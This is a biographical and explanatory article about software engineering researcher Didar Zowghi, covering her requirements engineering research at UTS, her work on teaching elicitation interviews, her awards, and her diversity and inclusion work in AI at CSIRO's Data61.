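# Didar Zowghi: from requirements engineering at UTS to diversity and inclusion in AI at CSIRO's Data61

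## Who is Didar Zowghi, and how did she become a professor of software engineering?

Didar Zowghi is a software engineering researcher in Sydney, Australia. She spent about 22 years at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), where she became a full professor in 2008. Her field there was requirements engineering, the part of software development that involves finding out, recording, checking and managing what a system has to do. Since January 2022 she has worked at Data61, the data and digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. According to her CSIRO staff profile, *Prof Didar Zowghi*, she now leads a science team on diversity and inclusion in artificial intelligence (AI) and on requirements engineering for responsible AI. Responsible AI is AI that is built and used according to stated ethical principles, such as fairness and accountability.

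For two decades, Zowghi studied how software developers find out what people need from a system. When she turned to AI, she continued with the same problem, studying whom the builders of an AI system consult and whom they leave out.

### Requirements, stakeholders and elicitation

If a medical clinic wants a website to replace its telephone bookings, "A patient can cancel an appointment up to two hours before it starts" is a requirement, meaning something the website must do. A requirement can also be a quality the website must have for the people it affects. For instance, a blind patient must be able to book using screen-reading software and no other help. Developers who don't know about these needs can write flawless code and still deliver a website that fails. *Requirements Engineering*, from the Interaction Design Foundation, quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between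 requirements work, which is "designing the right thing", and software engineering, which is "designing the thing right".

The clinic's stakeholders are the patients who will use the website, the partners who pay for it, the developers, the receptionists whose work it changes, and the daughter who makes appointments for her elderly father. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook, in *Requirements Engineering*, a 2000 overview of the field, define stakeholders as individuals or organisations who stand to gain or lose from a system's success or failure. Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, a 2005 survey chapter, define them as people who have an interest in a system or are affected in some way by its development and introduction, and say that developers must therefore consult them. They add that the paying customer is usually the most visible stakeholder, but that in some cases the actual users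 matter more.

Elicitation means drawing requirements out of stakeholders, often by interview. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook explain that researchers prefer the term to "capture", which suggests that requirements are already there for anyone to collect by asking the right questions. The clinic's receptionist may describe the booking rules accurately but forget to mention that she keeps two slots free every morning for emergencies, because she does it without thinking. A developer who relied on the interview alone would let patients book those slots in advance. Drawing on cognitive psychology, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook explain that experts have a lot of tacit knowledge they cannot examine by introspection, so what they tell an analyst may not match what they do.

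Zowghi and Coulin divide elicitation into five kinds of activity. At the clinic, the requirements engineer would begin by studying how bookings work today, who answers to whom, and what rules limit any change. She would then look for sources of requirements, including people, the old appointment system and its paper forms. Next, she would work out who the stakeholders are and who can speak for each group. Then she would choose her techniques. Zowghi and Coulin recommend a mixture, since an analyst may otherwise fall back on her favourite method or the only one she knows. Finally, she would draw out the detailed requirements, usually over several rounds. In practice, the number of rounds often depends on time and money rather than on whether the requirements are complete.

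Besides asking questions and noting the answers, the requirements engineer has to make sure that everyone in a group session gets a chance to speak and that the discussion stays relevant to the system. If the doctors want twenty-minute appointments and the partners want ten, she has to mediate. She often writes the resulting document, which may become the basis of a contract, and she may have to think on behalf of designers, testers and maintenance staff who have not yet joined the project.

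Requirements engineering, as Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe it, begins with elicitation. Engineers also model and analyse the requirements, communicate them, get stakeholders to agree on them, and revise them as circumstances change. Most of the effort falls early in a project because a misunderstood or forgotten requirement costs more to fix the later someone notices it. The field draws on psychology, anthropology, sociology and linguistics as well as computer science, so its researchers spend much of their time studying how people talk to each other.

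### From school in Iran to a doctorate at Macquarie

Zowghi finished high school in Iran, where she specialised in mathematics and sciences. She told Donnellan (2022), in *Meet Prof Didar Zowghi, Software Engineer for AI and AI Diversity*, that as a child she took electrical appliances apart at home to learn how they worked, then put them back together. Most of the public information about her early years is her own account from that interview.

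Zowghi went to England to take A levels, the examinations that lead to university there. She came to computing partly by luck, because her college offered a course in it. Calculators had fascinated her as a child, and she chose mathematics and computer science. She then earned an honours degree in computing at the University of Essex.

Her first job was as a graduate programmer at Honeywell Information Systems, a computer company. She later moved into analysis, design and software project management. Analysts consult the people who will use the software and describe what it should do, and programmers mostly work from that description. Zowghi and Coulin give "systems analyst" as another name for a requirements engineer, so Zowghi had done a version of the job before she became a scholar of it. She told Donnellan that she had enjoyed building new systems from scratch and seeing users satisfied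 with software that helped them in their daily work.

Zowghi worked in industry in Australia as well as in Britain, and the University of Technology Sydney also lists "consultant" among her roles. Neither the university nor CSIRO gives dates for this work or names an Australian employer.

In Australia, she earned a master's degree in computer science and then a PhD in software engineering at Macquarie University in Sydney. She said the two degrees helped her move from industry to academia. CSIRO scholarships helped pay for both. When CSIRO hired her in 2022, she told Donnellan the job was a chance to give something back to the organisation that had supported her early on.

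Her public profiles give no years for her three degrees, but two publication records narrow down the date of her doctorate a little. The earliest paper in one bibliographic database's entry for her, *Didar Zowghi*, dates from 1996. *A logical framework for modeling and reasoning about the evolution of requirements* (Zowghi and Offen, 1997), which uses formal logic to describe how requirements change, lists her address as Macquarie's Joint Research Centre for Advanced Systems Engineering. She was therefore doing research at Macquarie in the second half of the 1990s, and probably working on her PhD, but neither record shows when she finished it.

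In 2022, Zowghi spoke of an academic career of more than twenty years across three Sydney universities. One is UTS, and the other two are presumably Macquarie and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). But the appointments that UTS lists for her include no post at Macquarie, and none at UNSW before 2022. The list may omit a teaching or research job she held at either university before she came to UTS.

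### Appointments at UTS and elsewhere

Zowghi joined UTS in 2000. By December of that year she was the editor of the proceedings of an Australian workshop on requirements engineering, which the university's Faculty of Information Technology published and which include McGrath and Uden's *Capturing* (2000). The University of Technology Sydney gives these dates for her later appointments there and for two chairs at other universities:

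| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Associate professor, Faculty of Information Technology, UTS | July 2004 to March 2008 |
| Associate dean for research, Faculty of Information Technology, UTS | November 2006 to June 2008 |
| Director, research centre for Human-Centred Technology Design, UTS | 2007 to 2015 |
| Professor of software engineering, UTS | March 2008 to 2021 |
| Adjunct professor, Auckland University of Technology | 2012 to 2021 |
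| Deputy dean, Graduate Research School, UTS | July 2019 to December 2021 |
| Conjoint professor, UNSW | January 2022 to May 2025 |
| Emeritus professor, UTS | from November 2022 |

The university does not state her rank for the first four years. An associate professor in Australia ranks one step below a full professor, teaches, and supervises research students. According to the University of Technology Sydney, Zowghi has supervised many master's and doctoral students to completion, in Australia and abroad.

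Zowghi was still an associate professor when she became associate dean for research, her first leadership post with a known date. An associate dean for research oversees a faculty's grants, its research output and the conditions in which its staff and research students work. Within months she also became director of the Human-Centred Technology Design centre, and for a few months in 2008 she held both posts along with her new professorship. She directed the centre for about eight years, longer than she held any other leadership post. Human-centred design fits technology to the people who will use it, so the post was close to her own research.

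Zowghi was promoted to full professor at UTS in March 2008, less than four years after she became an associate professor. When Donnellan asked for her career highlights, she named this promotion, "in a male dominated field", as one of the two that stood out for her personally. According to STEM Women's *Didar Zowghi*, a profile from her time as deputy dean, she received more than $3 million in competitive research grants. These included awards from the Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of university research outside medicine, and federal grants for joint work with China. She did much of her fieldwork with Australian software organisations, on subjects ranging from development teams spread across several countries to learning on mobile phones.

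Several of her posts have no published dates. She headed the Department of Software Engineering. She also directed Women in Engineering and Information Technology, in keeping with her long support for efforts to bring more women into technical courses and careers. Scimex's *Professor Didar Zowghi*, last updated in September 2017, lists this role as current, whereas STEM Women lists it as finished, so she must have left it between late 2017 and the end of 2021. PPI's *Didar Zowghi* (2009), an entry in a systems engineering directory, adds three more posts: director of the university's requirements engineering laboratory, leader of its requirements engineering research group, and co-director of a centre for object technology, an approach that builds programs out of self-contained units. The directory still listed her as "Dr" in October 2009, a year and a half after she became a professor, so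 these posts may date from somewhat earlier.

Her last full-time post at UTS was deputy dean of the Graduate Research School, which deals with research master's and doctoral students across the university. A deputy dean shares responsibility for their admission, supervision and progress. She left the post on 9 December 2021 and started at Data61 in January 2022.

UTS made her an emeritus professor on 30 November 2022. This is an honorary title for a professor who has left the staff. The university's list of appointments shows her regular professorship as continuing to the present, but its biography of her gives 2021 as the end date. The biography is more likely to be right, because she has worked for CSIRO since January 2022.

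Zowghi held her two professorships outside UTS alongside her main job. She was an adjunct professor at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand for about nine years, which made her part of its academic community but not its regular staff. UNSW gives the similar title of "conjoint professor" to people whose main employer is another organisation. UTS dates her UNSW appointment from 3 January 2022 to 2 May 2025. CSIRO and Researchr, a website for academic conferences, still mentioned the title in 2026, but they say she received it in 2022 and give no end date, so their information is most likely out of date.

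## What did her research on requirements find?

Zowghi's earliest papers are about how changing one requirement affects the others. Suppose the clinic moves its cancellation deadline from two hours before an appointment to twenty-four. The cancellation link that the website texts to patients three hours before the appointment would then be useless. On a system with thousands of requirements, nobody can spot every such effect by reading them. Zowghi and her colleagues Ghose and Peppas treated this as a problem in logic in *A framework for reasoning about requirements evolution* (1996).

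### Requirements as a logical theory

In logic, a theory is a set of starting statements, called axioms, together with everything that follows from them. In their 1997 framework, Zowghi and Offen treated a set of requirements as a theory. The axioms are the written requirements, and the theory also contains their consequences, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Suppose a clinic requires that patients can cancel until two hours before an appointment, and that its website immediately offers every cancelled slot to the waiting list. A patient on the list may then get an offer with two hours' notice, which the clinic has committed itself to even though nobody asked for it.

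A change to the requirements is then a step from one theory to another. Zowghi and Offen took their account of this step from belief revision, a branch of logic that deals with how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. The usual aim is to restore consistency while giving up as little as possible.

They also used nonmonotonic logic, which, unlike ordinary logic, allows a new premise to cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a patient who knows that a clinic opens on weekdays concludes that it will be open on Monday, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Monday is a public holiday. This logic suits requirements because people tend to state the general rule first and remember the exceptions later.

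Zowghi and Offen wanted each change to leave the requirements both consistent and complete. *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution* (2003), by Zowghi and Vincenzo Gervasi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, later showed how these aims can conflict. Requirements are consistent if they contain no contradiction, and complete if they entail everything they are supposed to. An engineer can check consistency from the document alone, but she has to check completeness against something outside it. Deleting a requirement to end a contradiction may leave a need unmet, and adding one to meet a need may create a contradiction.

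Their example is an automatic gate for an office building. The customer, a security officer, wants only authorised people to get in. Three sets of statements matter here: the requirements R, the facts about the building and its users D, and the specification S, which describes what the machine will do. The engineer has to show that

S ∪ D ⊨ R

which means that the specification and the facts, taken together, entail the requirements. She also has to show that S and D do not contradict each other, since the machine would otherwise have to do something impossible.

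Engineers usually get from a business need to a specification through several drafts, so Zowghi and Gervasi applied the same test to each successive draft. In one draft, anyone who has an authorised card can enter. In the next, the gate opens when someone swipes an authorised card and otherwise stays locked. Smack, a small program they wrote that tries every combination of true and false statements, found a counterexample in which a woman with a valid card stays outside because she doesn't swipe it, although the previous draft let her in just for having the card. They fixed the gap by stating an implicit assumption, that the system presumes a person has no card until she swipes one.

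Zowghi and Gervasi proved that the final specification satisfies the original business need if every draft is consistent with the facts, and every draft and its facts entail the previous draft and its facts. An engineer can therefore replace one large proof with a chain of small ones. But the chain starts from the customer's first statement of the need, which Zowghi and Gervasi assume is correct. Every proof could still succeed even if the security officer forgot about an employee in a wheelchair who can't reach the card reader.

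### CARL: finding contradictions in plain English

Most stakeholders can't read formal logic, so they can't check whether an engineer's formulas express what they meant. Zowghi, Gervasi and Andrew McRae addressed this with a prototype tool called CARL, introduced in *Using default reasoning to discover inconsistencies in natural language requirements* (2001). A longer article, *Reasoning about inconsistencies in natural language requirements*, followed in 2005. Stakeholders write in English, and a parser turns their sentences into logical statements. CARL then looks for contradictions in two ways. Theorem proving derives consequences from the requirements, step by step, to see whether they include both a statement and its opposite. Model checking searches possible situations for one in which the requirements cannot all hold.

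The gate can show how this works if it has two stakeholders. (In Zowghi and Gervasi's version, the same customer makes both demands.)

- The fire warden wants the gate open in an emergency.
- The security officer wants the gate locked unless someone swipes an authorised card.
- It is a fact about gates that they can't be open and locked at the same time.

Each rule is sensible, and a reader could easily approve the list. The three statements are even logically compatible, because all of them hold if emergencies happen only while somebody is swiping a card. But if there is a fire and nobody is at the card reader, the warden's rule requires the gate to be open and the officer's rule requires it to be locked. The other three combinations of emergency and card cause no trouble. CARL searches for scenarios because a contradiction like this appears only in a particular situation. In *AFSCR*, a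 paper on a different method for finding conflicts, Deb and Chaki (2019) describe CARL's procedure as a brute-force search, with some shortcuts, for contradictions latent in the requirements.

Once CARL has found the conflict, the team has to work with contradictory requirements until someone decides what to do. Ordinary logic is a poor tool for this because a contradiction makes every statement provable. Default reasoning, a kind of nonmonotonic logic, lets the engineer mark a requirement as a default, which holds unless something firmer contradicts it. If she makes the officer's rule a default, the gate stays locked on an ordinary night. During a fire, the warden's rule overrides the officer's rule, which stays in the document and applies again the next day.

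If she marks both rules as defaults, the logic allows the gate to be either open or locked during a fire and doesn't rank the two outcomes. The warden and the officer have to decide together. In their own version, Zowghi and Gervasi added "unless there is an emergency" to the locking rule.

One of the method's limits is the translation from English. Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues, who built a later tool of the same general kind, warn in *ARSENAL* (2014) that an apparent contradiction may come from their software misreading a sentence and not from the requirements. When they reworded 40 sentences from "if A then B" to "B if A", which means the same, their tool produced the right formula for only 65% of them. They did not test CARL, but any tool that parses English before reasoning about it can make this kind of error.

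According to Deb and Chaki, even the extended CARL struggles with complex requirements because it uses propositional logic, in which each basic statement is a single unit that is either true or false. An engineer can't write "every patient has a doctor" as one general rule and instead needs a separate statement for each patient. The number of possible combinations of true and false also doubles with each added statement. Smack's gate example has ten basic statements and so 1,024 combinations, while forty statements would give over a trillion.

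The evidence for CARL is also thin. Zowghi and Gervasi illustrated it with a classic example of stakeholders in conflict, which shows that the method can work but not how often it would help a real project. They considered formal proof too costly or impractical for many systems, and necessary mainly where safety is at stake. For ordinary business software, they accepted careful inspection by people.

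Researchers are still working on the same problem with newer tools. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes software that translates all the requirements into one logical model. If they can't all hold, a solver identifies a subset that conflicts. The software also translates each requirement several times and flags it as ambiguous if the translations disagree, which partly addresses the misreading problem. Other researchers ask a language model directly instead of using logic. *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering* describes more than 21,000 pairs of requirements built from real German-language ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged them much better than older models trained for the task. But checking one pair at a time misses contradictions that arise only when three or more requirements are combined. In 2003, Zowghi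 and Gervasi had criticised earlier research for assuming that an inconsistency always lies between two parts of a specification.

### How much requirements change, and why

While still working on CARL, Zowghi began to collect data from software companies. Her logical work had described how requirements ought to change, and she now wanted to know how much they actually change, why, and whether it matters. Researchers call this tendency to change "requirements volatility".

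For *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance* (2002), Zowghi and Nurmuliani, who later became her doctoral student, wrote to senior executives at 430 Australian companies and asked each about one recent software project. They received 92 replies, which they reported as a 21% response rate, but 40 of those companies did not develop software themselves. Their findings therefore rest on 52 projects, from about 12% of the companies they approached. The projects took between one and 3,000 person-months of work, and the average team had 15 people.

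The executives rated statements about their project on a five-point scale. Zowghi and Nurmuliani had expected three components of volatility, but the answers supported only two: how much the requirements fluctuated and how much the stakeholders disagreed about them. The more volatile the requirements were, the less likely the project was to finish on time (a correlation of −0.41) or within budget (−0.31). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so these are moderate, and most of the difference between projects must have other causes.

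Zowghi and Nurmuliani write of the "impact" of volatility, but a survey like this cannot show causation. The executives answered from memory, and the same person usually judged both the requirements and the outcome. Someone whose project ran late may well remember more changes. People also have more time to change their minds when a project runs late.

The authors considered change constructive before the stakeholders sign off the requirements document, but potentially destructive afterwards. The executives reported a lot of change during requirements analysis and less later on, with a small rise during coding and in-house testing. Frequent communication between users and developers and the use of a defined method for analysing requirements affected how stable the requirements were.

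A case study avoided relying on people's memories by using a company's own records. Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, followed one release of a large product at a company they call Global Development Systems. The release had about eight million lines of code and 120 full-time developers. The researchers read the forms on which staff requested changes, compared them with other project documents, and interviewed managers and technical leaders.

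The researchers measured volatility as the number of requirements that developers added, deleted or modified in a period, divided by the total number of requirements. If a system has 500 requirements and the team adds 10, deletes 5 and rewrites 15, volatility is 30 out of 500, or 6%. This release also had an overall volatility of 6%, which they considered tolerable. The measure is easy to calculate but crude, because correcting a number counts as much as adding a feature.

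Over 16 months, staff submitted 78 change requests, of which 42 concerned requirements. Volatility reached 16.85% in May 2002, as reviews of the requirements document were finishing and design was starting, and was close to zero by October. The executives in the survey had described similar timing for most changes.

The main causes of requirements changes were changes in customers' needs or the market, changes in company policy, and the developers' growing understanding of the product. Some changes therefore corrected the developers' early misunderstandings, and banning all changes after sign-off would have kept those misunderstandings in the product. Nurmuliani and colleagues also found that the company's forms often contained too little information about why someone wanted a change, and that staff had not fully worked out what each change would affect.

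Zowghi was one of two supervisors of the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects* (Nurmuliani, 2007). Nurmuliani added a second release from the same company and asked developers to sort cards describing change requests into categories of their own. The thesis also evaluates a new process and form for requesting changes. The research describes one company in detail, but a small firm whose customers work in the same building might be very different.

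### Distance, users and privacy

Zowghi and Daniela Damian, another software engineering researcher, examined how distance affects requirements work in *RE challenges in multi-site software development organisations* (2003), a field study of Global Development Systems. The company had developers at three sites in Australia and one in New Zealand, managers in the United States who set the product's direction, and customers on five continents. They found that poor remote communication, weak knowledge sharing, cultural differences and time zones made it harder to gather and agree on requirements. People at different sites lacked a common understanding of what a requirement meant, knew little about each other's working conditions, and found it harder to build trust.

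A logic tool would be little help here, because two offices can approve the same sentence and expect different software even if the sentence contains no contradiction. The mix of elicitation techniques that Zowghi and Coulin recommended in their 2005 survey would help more, since an engineer who watches people work as well as interviewing them is more likely to notice the difference.

Most of this work assumes that developers build better systems when they involve users. Zowghi and Muneera Bano checked this assumption in *A systematic review on the relationship between user involvement and system success* (2015). In a systematic review, researchers search the literature by a fixed procedure and extract the same information from every study that meets their criteria. Zowghi and Bano found 87 empirical studies published between 1980 and 2012. User involvement contributed to system success in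 52 of them, had a negative effect in 12, and had an uncertain effect in 23.

About 60% of the studies support the common belief, which is less than one might expect for something software engineers had taken for granted for decades. A count like this also gives a small study the same weight as a large one. Bano and Zowghi concluded that the relationship is not direct. It may depend on which users take part, how much influence they have and when they join, but there was too little evidence to say how much each of these matters. Inviting a few users to a meeting after the main decisions have been made is involvement in some sense, but it probably doesn't help much.

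In *Requirements, Politics, or Individualism* (2021), Bano, Zowghi and Chetan Arora asked what makes a COVID-19 contact-tracing app succeed. Such an app uses Bluetooth to record which phones have been near each other, so that it can warn people who have been close to someone infected. Both people must have the app, so it depends unusually heavily on how many people use it. If 40% of a population uses it and people mix at random, it can record only 16% of their encounters (0.4 × 0.4), and at 20% use only 4%.

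Privacy can affect how well a contact-tracing app works. Health officials may want a central record of contacts to trace an outbreak quickly, while many citizens don't want the government to record whom they meet. If developers side with the officials, the app collects more data from each user but may lose so many users that it detects fewer infections. Whether people install it also depends on how much they trust their government and how they weigh their own privacy against the health of others, and developers have little control over either.

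## How did she serve and teach her field, and what was she honoured for?

During this research, Zowghi also helped run her field's main yearly meeting, the IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference, or RE conference. (The IEEE is a large professional association for engineers and computer scientists.) The conference was formed in 2002 by merging two smaller ones, held in alternate years since the early 1990s. According to its website, it takes place on a different continent each year and several hundred researchers, practitioners, teachers and students attend. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the people who choose the papers have a good deal of influence over a field.

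### Chairing and editing

Zowghi has been on the conference's programme committee since 1998, two years before she joined UTS. The committee reads submitted papers and recommends which to accept. She was general chair in 2010, responsible for the whole event, and programme chair in 2015, leading the committee and overseeing the choice of papers.

Zowghi served an elected three-year term as chair of the conference's steering committee, from 2016 to 2018. The committee oversees the conference from year to year, and general and programme chairs join it for five years after their event. At the 2016 meeting in Beijing, she presented the conference's Lifetime Service Award to Martin Glinz of the University of Zurich, according to the university. She received the same award in 2019.

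CSIRO also lists her as an associate editor of *IEEE Software*, a magazine for practitioners as well as researchers, and of the *Requirements Engineering* journal. An associate editor finds reviewers for an article and recommends whether to publish it.

### How beginners go wrong in interviews

Zowghi had her students practise with role-played customers as early as 2003. Vilela and Ferrari (2021), in *SaPeer Approach for Training Requirements Analysts*, count her 2003 paper with S. Paryani among the first to propose role-play for teaching requirements engineering. Over the years she and her colleagues had warned students about likely mistakes as they thought of them, but they wanted a list based on observing real attempts.

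In *Learning from Mistakes* (2018), Bano, Zowghi and colleagues studied 110 first-year master's students in information technology at UTS. The students were taking a course that Zowghi had designed and taught, and worked in 28 teams of three or four. Each team received a one-page brief about a business that wanted a new system, then had three 15-minute interviews over three weeks to find out what the system should do. The study covers only the first interview.

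To prepare, the students had attended lectures and a practice workshop, and their teachers had told them to take an online course in interviewing. They could also watch recordings of good and bad interviews, and they had seen a list of common mistakes from an earlier, smaller study.

Muneera Bano played the customer for all 28 teams, so that everyone met the same person. After each interview she described how it had gone from the customer's side. Alessio Ferrari, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, sat in on the interviews and took notes. Two other people then listened to about seven hours of recordings independently: Paola Spoletini, a lecturer at Kennesaw State University in the United States, and Beatrice Donati, a business analyst. Bano and Zowghi sorted all the comments into 34 kinds of mistake, in seven groups that ranged from the wording of questions to teamwork. These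 were some of the most common:

| Mistake | Teams, out of 28 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking vague questions | 21 | "What are your expectations?" |
| Ending without a summary | 19 | The conversation stopped abruptly |
| Not building rapport | 16 | The students did not introduce themselves |
| Opening badly and asking questions in the wrong order | 15 | Asking how to measure success before asking about goals |
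| Not identifying other stakeholders | 12 | Nobody asked whom to interview next |

A clinic's owner could answer "What are your expectations?" with "a good website", and the team would learn nothing. Other questions were too technical. One team asked a customer with no technical background about the "minimum viable product", developers' jargon for the simplest version worth releasing. A summary at the end matters because it lets the customer correct anything the team has misunderstood.

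The twelve teams that failed to identify other stakeholders might have left the clinic without hearing about the receptionist or the slots she keeps free for emergencies. Bano and colleagues cite two possible explanations from earlier research. Analysts may think it is obvious who the stakeholders are, or they may prefer to deal with fewer people because there is less disagreement in a smaller group.

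Experience did not necessarily help. One student who had worked as a business analyst relied on that experience instead of planning with his team. The researchers blamed his overconfidence and intimidating manner for the team's extra mistakes, though this is only one case. They also read the minutes each team wrote afterwards, and found that teams that had asked poor questions or left out important ones generally showed a poorer understanding of what the customer wanted. They did not claim that the mistakes caused this.

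Bano was the students' tutor, their customer and one of the researchers, which could have affected how the students behaved and how she judged them. Most of the students were not native English speakers, and it is unusual for four people to question one customer for 15 minutes. The researchers also didn't compare the students with experienced analysts, so some of these mistakes may be just as common among professionals. The exact counts probably wouldn't hold elsewhere, but the list of mistakes is still useful to teachers. The conference chose the study as one of its two best research papers of 2018.

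### From a list of mistakes to SaPeer

Bano, Zowghi and colleagues next examined whether students stop making these mistakes with practice. In *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2019), they repeated the exercise with 138 new students in 34 teams, this time hiring two doctoral students to play the customers. They analysed all three interviews by nine of the teams: the three with the highest marks for their final requirements document, three with average marks and the three with the lowest. Two reviewers scored each recording without knowing which team it came from or whether it was the first, second or third interview.

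The teams did not improve overall. They listened better and asked fewer vague questions, but left out more of the important questions as time went on. Bano and colleagues suggest the later interviews were harder. Each team had to question a new stakeholder, such as a technical expert, and many students didn't realise this person might have different goals from the business owner. The scoring may also have been somewhat unfair to the later interviews, because the researchers based their list of mistakes on first meetings only. Interview scores were not clearly related to the marks for the final document.

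The tutors had commented on each team's minutes and told the whole class about the most common problems. The researchers concluded that such general feedback was not enough, and that students needed to find the mistakes in their own interviews.

That is the idea of SaPeer, short for "self-assessment and peer review", which Ferrari, Spoletini, Bano and Zowghi first presented at the 2019 RE conference. A student goes through seven steps:

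1. She watches a 20-minute video on how to interview.
2. She interviews a tutor who plays a customer, and records the conversation.
3. She watches a second video, about the common mistakes.
4. She listens to her own recording and rates it for 32 of the 34 mistakes. (The other two don't apply to one person interviewing online.)
5. She rates another student's interview in the same way.
6. She interviews a different tutor about a different product.
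7. She reflects on the experience and says which steps were useful and which were difficult.

In *SAPEER and REVERSESAPEER* (2020), Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues tested the method on 43 graduate students at Kennesaw State. They randomly assigned 21 to SaPeer and 22 to a control group, which went straight from the first interview to the second and did the reviewing afterwards. Sixteen students in the SaPeer group and 18 in the control group produced usable results.

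Each interview received a mistake score from 1 to 5, the average of the student's own ratings and those of a fellow student. The researchers measured improvement as the score for the first interview divided by the score for the second:

E = M₁ / M₂

A student whose score fell from 3.0 to 2.4 would have an E of 1.25, and anything above 1 is an improvement. The SaPeer group made far fewer mistakes in the second interview, with an average drop of about one standard deviation, but the control group improved too. Chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large as SaPeer's about 7.5% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

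The extra steps made a significant difference to only two mistakes: ending without a summary and asking the customer for solutions. Both are easy to correct once someone points them out. The control group seemed to improve more in planning, perhaps because they learned to plan by running out of time, though the difference could also be due to chance. Ferrari and colleagues accept that a teacher short of time could skip the reviewing and concentrate on the interviews.

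With only 34 students, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The scores were also rough, since a tutor's independent ratings of 20 of the interviews had a correlation of only 0.31 with the students' ratings. The trial is therefore decent evidence that students do better in a second interview, but weak evidence that SaPeer is better than practice alone.

Even without SaPeer, the Kennesaw students improved, while the Sydney teams did not. One likely reason is that both Kennesaw interviews were first meetings with a business owner, so the students did much the same task twice. The Sydney students had to question different kinds of stakeholder about the same system, which is closer to what an analyst does on a real project.

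Ferrari and colleagues also tried a variation, ReverseSaPeer, in which the student plays the customer in the second interview and a trained analyst asks the questions. In their essays about it, more than 85% of the 41 participants described some benefit, and many said they had seen how a good interview works. But the researchers did not test whether these students became better interviewers.

Teachers elsewhere can use SaPeer because its videos, slides and questionnaires are free to download. Vilela tried a shorter version in Brazil, where she was the only tutor for 24 students and had only five days of classes. Vilela and Ferrari found that her students made broadly the same mistakes as the Americans, including forgetting to ask about other stakeholders. One exception was the closing summary, which most of her teams remembered because she had told them about it in advance. *LLMREI* (2025)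 adapted the questionnaire to assess interviews conducted by a chatbot instead of a student.

Zowghi and her three co-authors taught SaPeer at the IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference on 15 August 2022. The conference's *RE 2022 tutorialstrack* (2022) describes an online session for young researchers and teachers, who would conduct an interview and then assess it.

### Teaching, mentoring and women in engineering

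Three days later, Zowghi gave a keynote at the same conference about her 20 years of teaching. In the abstract of *Requirements Engineering Education and Training*, she explains that students have to learn to work with stakeholders as well as to model and check requirements, and that they can't learn many of these skills from lectures or simple computer exercises. She also planned to challenge her colleagues to invent more engaging activities for future students. Her research supports the point about lectures, since the Sydney students had sat through several before making those mistakes.

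Much of her recent service has been for people early in their careers. Researchr lists her as chair of the 2021 RE conference's doctoral symposium, where PhD students present unfinished research and get advice from senior academics. In 2022 she was the conference's mentoring chair, and in 2023 she co-chaired the doctoral symposium at the International Conference on Software Engineering. At the 2025 RE conference she chaired sessions of a symposium for new faculty, led its discussion of work-life balance, and drew on her own experience in a talk on surviving and thriving in academia.

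CSIRO describes her as an advocate of gender and racial equality at work, and says she is well known for helping students and academic staff with career decisions in Australia and abroad. But her CSIRO profile doesn't describe her work or achievements as Director of Women in Engineering and IT at UTS. The best outside evidence for this side of her career is an award she received in 2022.

### Her two main awards

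The RE conference gave Zowghi its Lifetime Service Award in 2019, the year after her term as steering committee chair ended. The award is for service to the conference and to requirements engineers generally, so it recognises her two decades of committee work. The conference's list of winners goes back to 2010. She is the fifteenth person on it and the third woman, after Nancy Mead and Jane Cleland-Huang.

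In 2022 she won the Distinguished Education Award from the software engineering community of the IEEE Computer Society. According to the society's *TCSE Awards*, the award goes to one person for outstanding or sustained contributions to software engineering education, and candidates cannot nominate themselves. Zowghi was cited for her "long-term efforts to increase diversity in the student body studying computer programming". Her citation doesn't mention role-play, interviews or SaPeer, whereas Peter Sawyer's 2024 citation for the same award singles out requirements engineering education. The society lists her under CSIRO's Data61, but she had only just moved there, so the work honoured must date mostly from her years at UTS.

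## What has she done at CSIRO's Data61 since 2022?

Zowghi joined Data61 in January 2022 as its lead for software engineering for AI. She told Donnellan that CSIRO's scholarships were one reason for the move, that her research fitted Data61's, and that she wanted to support Australia's national AI programmes. She planned to build a team, and to work out what responsible AI means and how organisations can achieve it in practice. She thought AI systems had biases built into them mainly because of a lack of diversity and inclusion.

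By September 2022 she was chairing the diversity and inclusion think tank of the National AI Centre, the Australian body for AI adoption. In an interview that month with Donnellan (2022), she argued that testing and expertise alone are not enough. She said developers have to put inclusion into practice "right from the beginning", and people with different life experiences should take part at every stage. She traced her concern to the discrimination she faced in Iran as a girl from a persecuted religious minority, and to the racial and gender prejudice she later faced in England and Australia.

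Her closest colleague at Data61 is Muneera Bano, with whom she had already written the review of user involvement and the studies of student interviews. Bano left Pakistan for Australia in 2012, earned a PhD in software engineering at UTS in 2015, and lectured at Swinburne and Deakin universities. She told Donnellan (2022) that she joined Data61's diversity and inclusion programme in August 2022.

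The group's staff page, CSIRO's *TEAM*, also lists Rifat Ara Shams, a postdoctoral fellow who studies human values in software, and Vincenzo Gervasi, an outside collaborator who was Zowghi's co-author on consistency and CARL. Francesca da Rimini helped write the team's guidelines, and Sidra Malik led its survey of AI practitioners.

### From guidelines to requirements

In *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, Zowghi and da Rimini (2023) define diversity as the representation of people's different attributes in a group or society. These attributes include race, sex, age, religion, disability and combinations of these. They define inclusion as actively involving the most relevant of these people, both those who affect an AI system and those it affects. If a clinic set up a panel of patients of every age and background but never consulted them, it would have diversity without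 inclusion.

They divide the world around an AI system into five "pillars" and give guidelines for each:

| Pillar | What it covers | Example of their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Those who build, use or feel the effects of the system | Don't expect a team member from a minority to stand in for everyone in it |
| Data | What developers collect and how they label it | Let people opt out where possible |
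| Process | Work before, during and after development | Assess possible harms together with the communities concerned |
| System | The AI system in its setting | Recruit test users with different needs and abilities |
| Governance | Rules and oversight | Develop legal and risk frameworks that guide inclusive practice |

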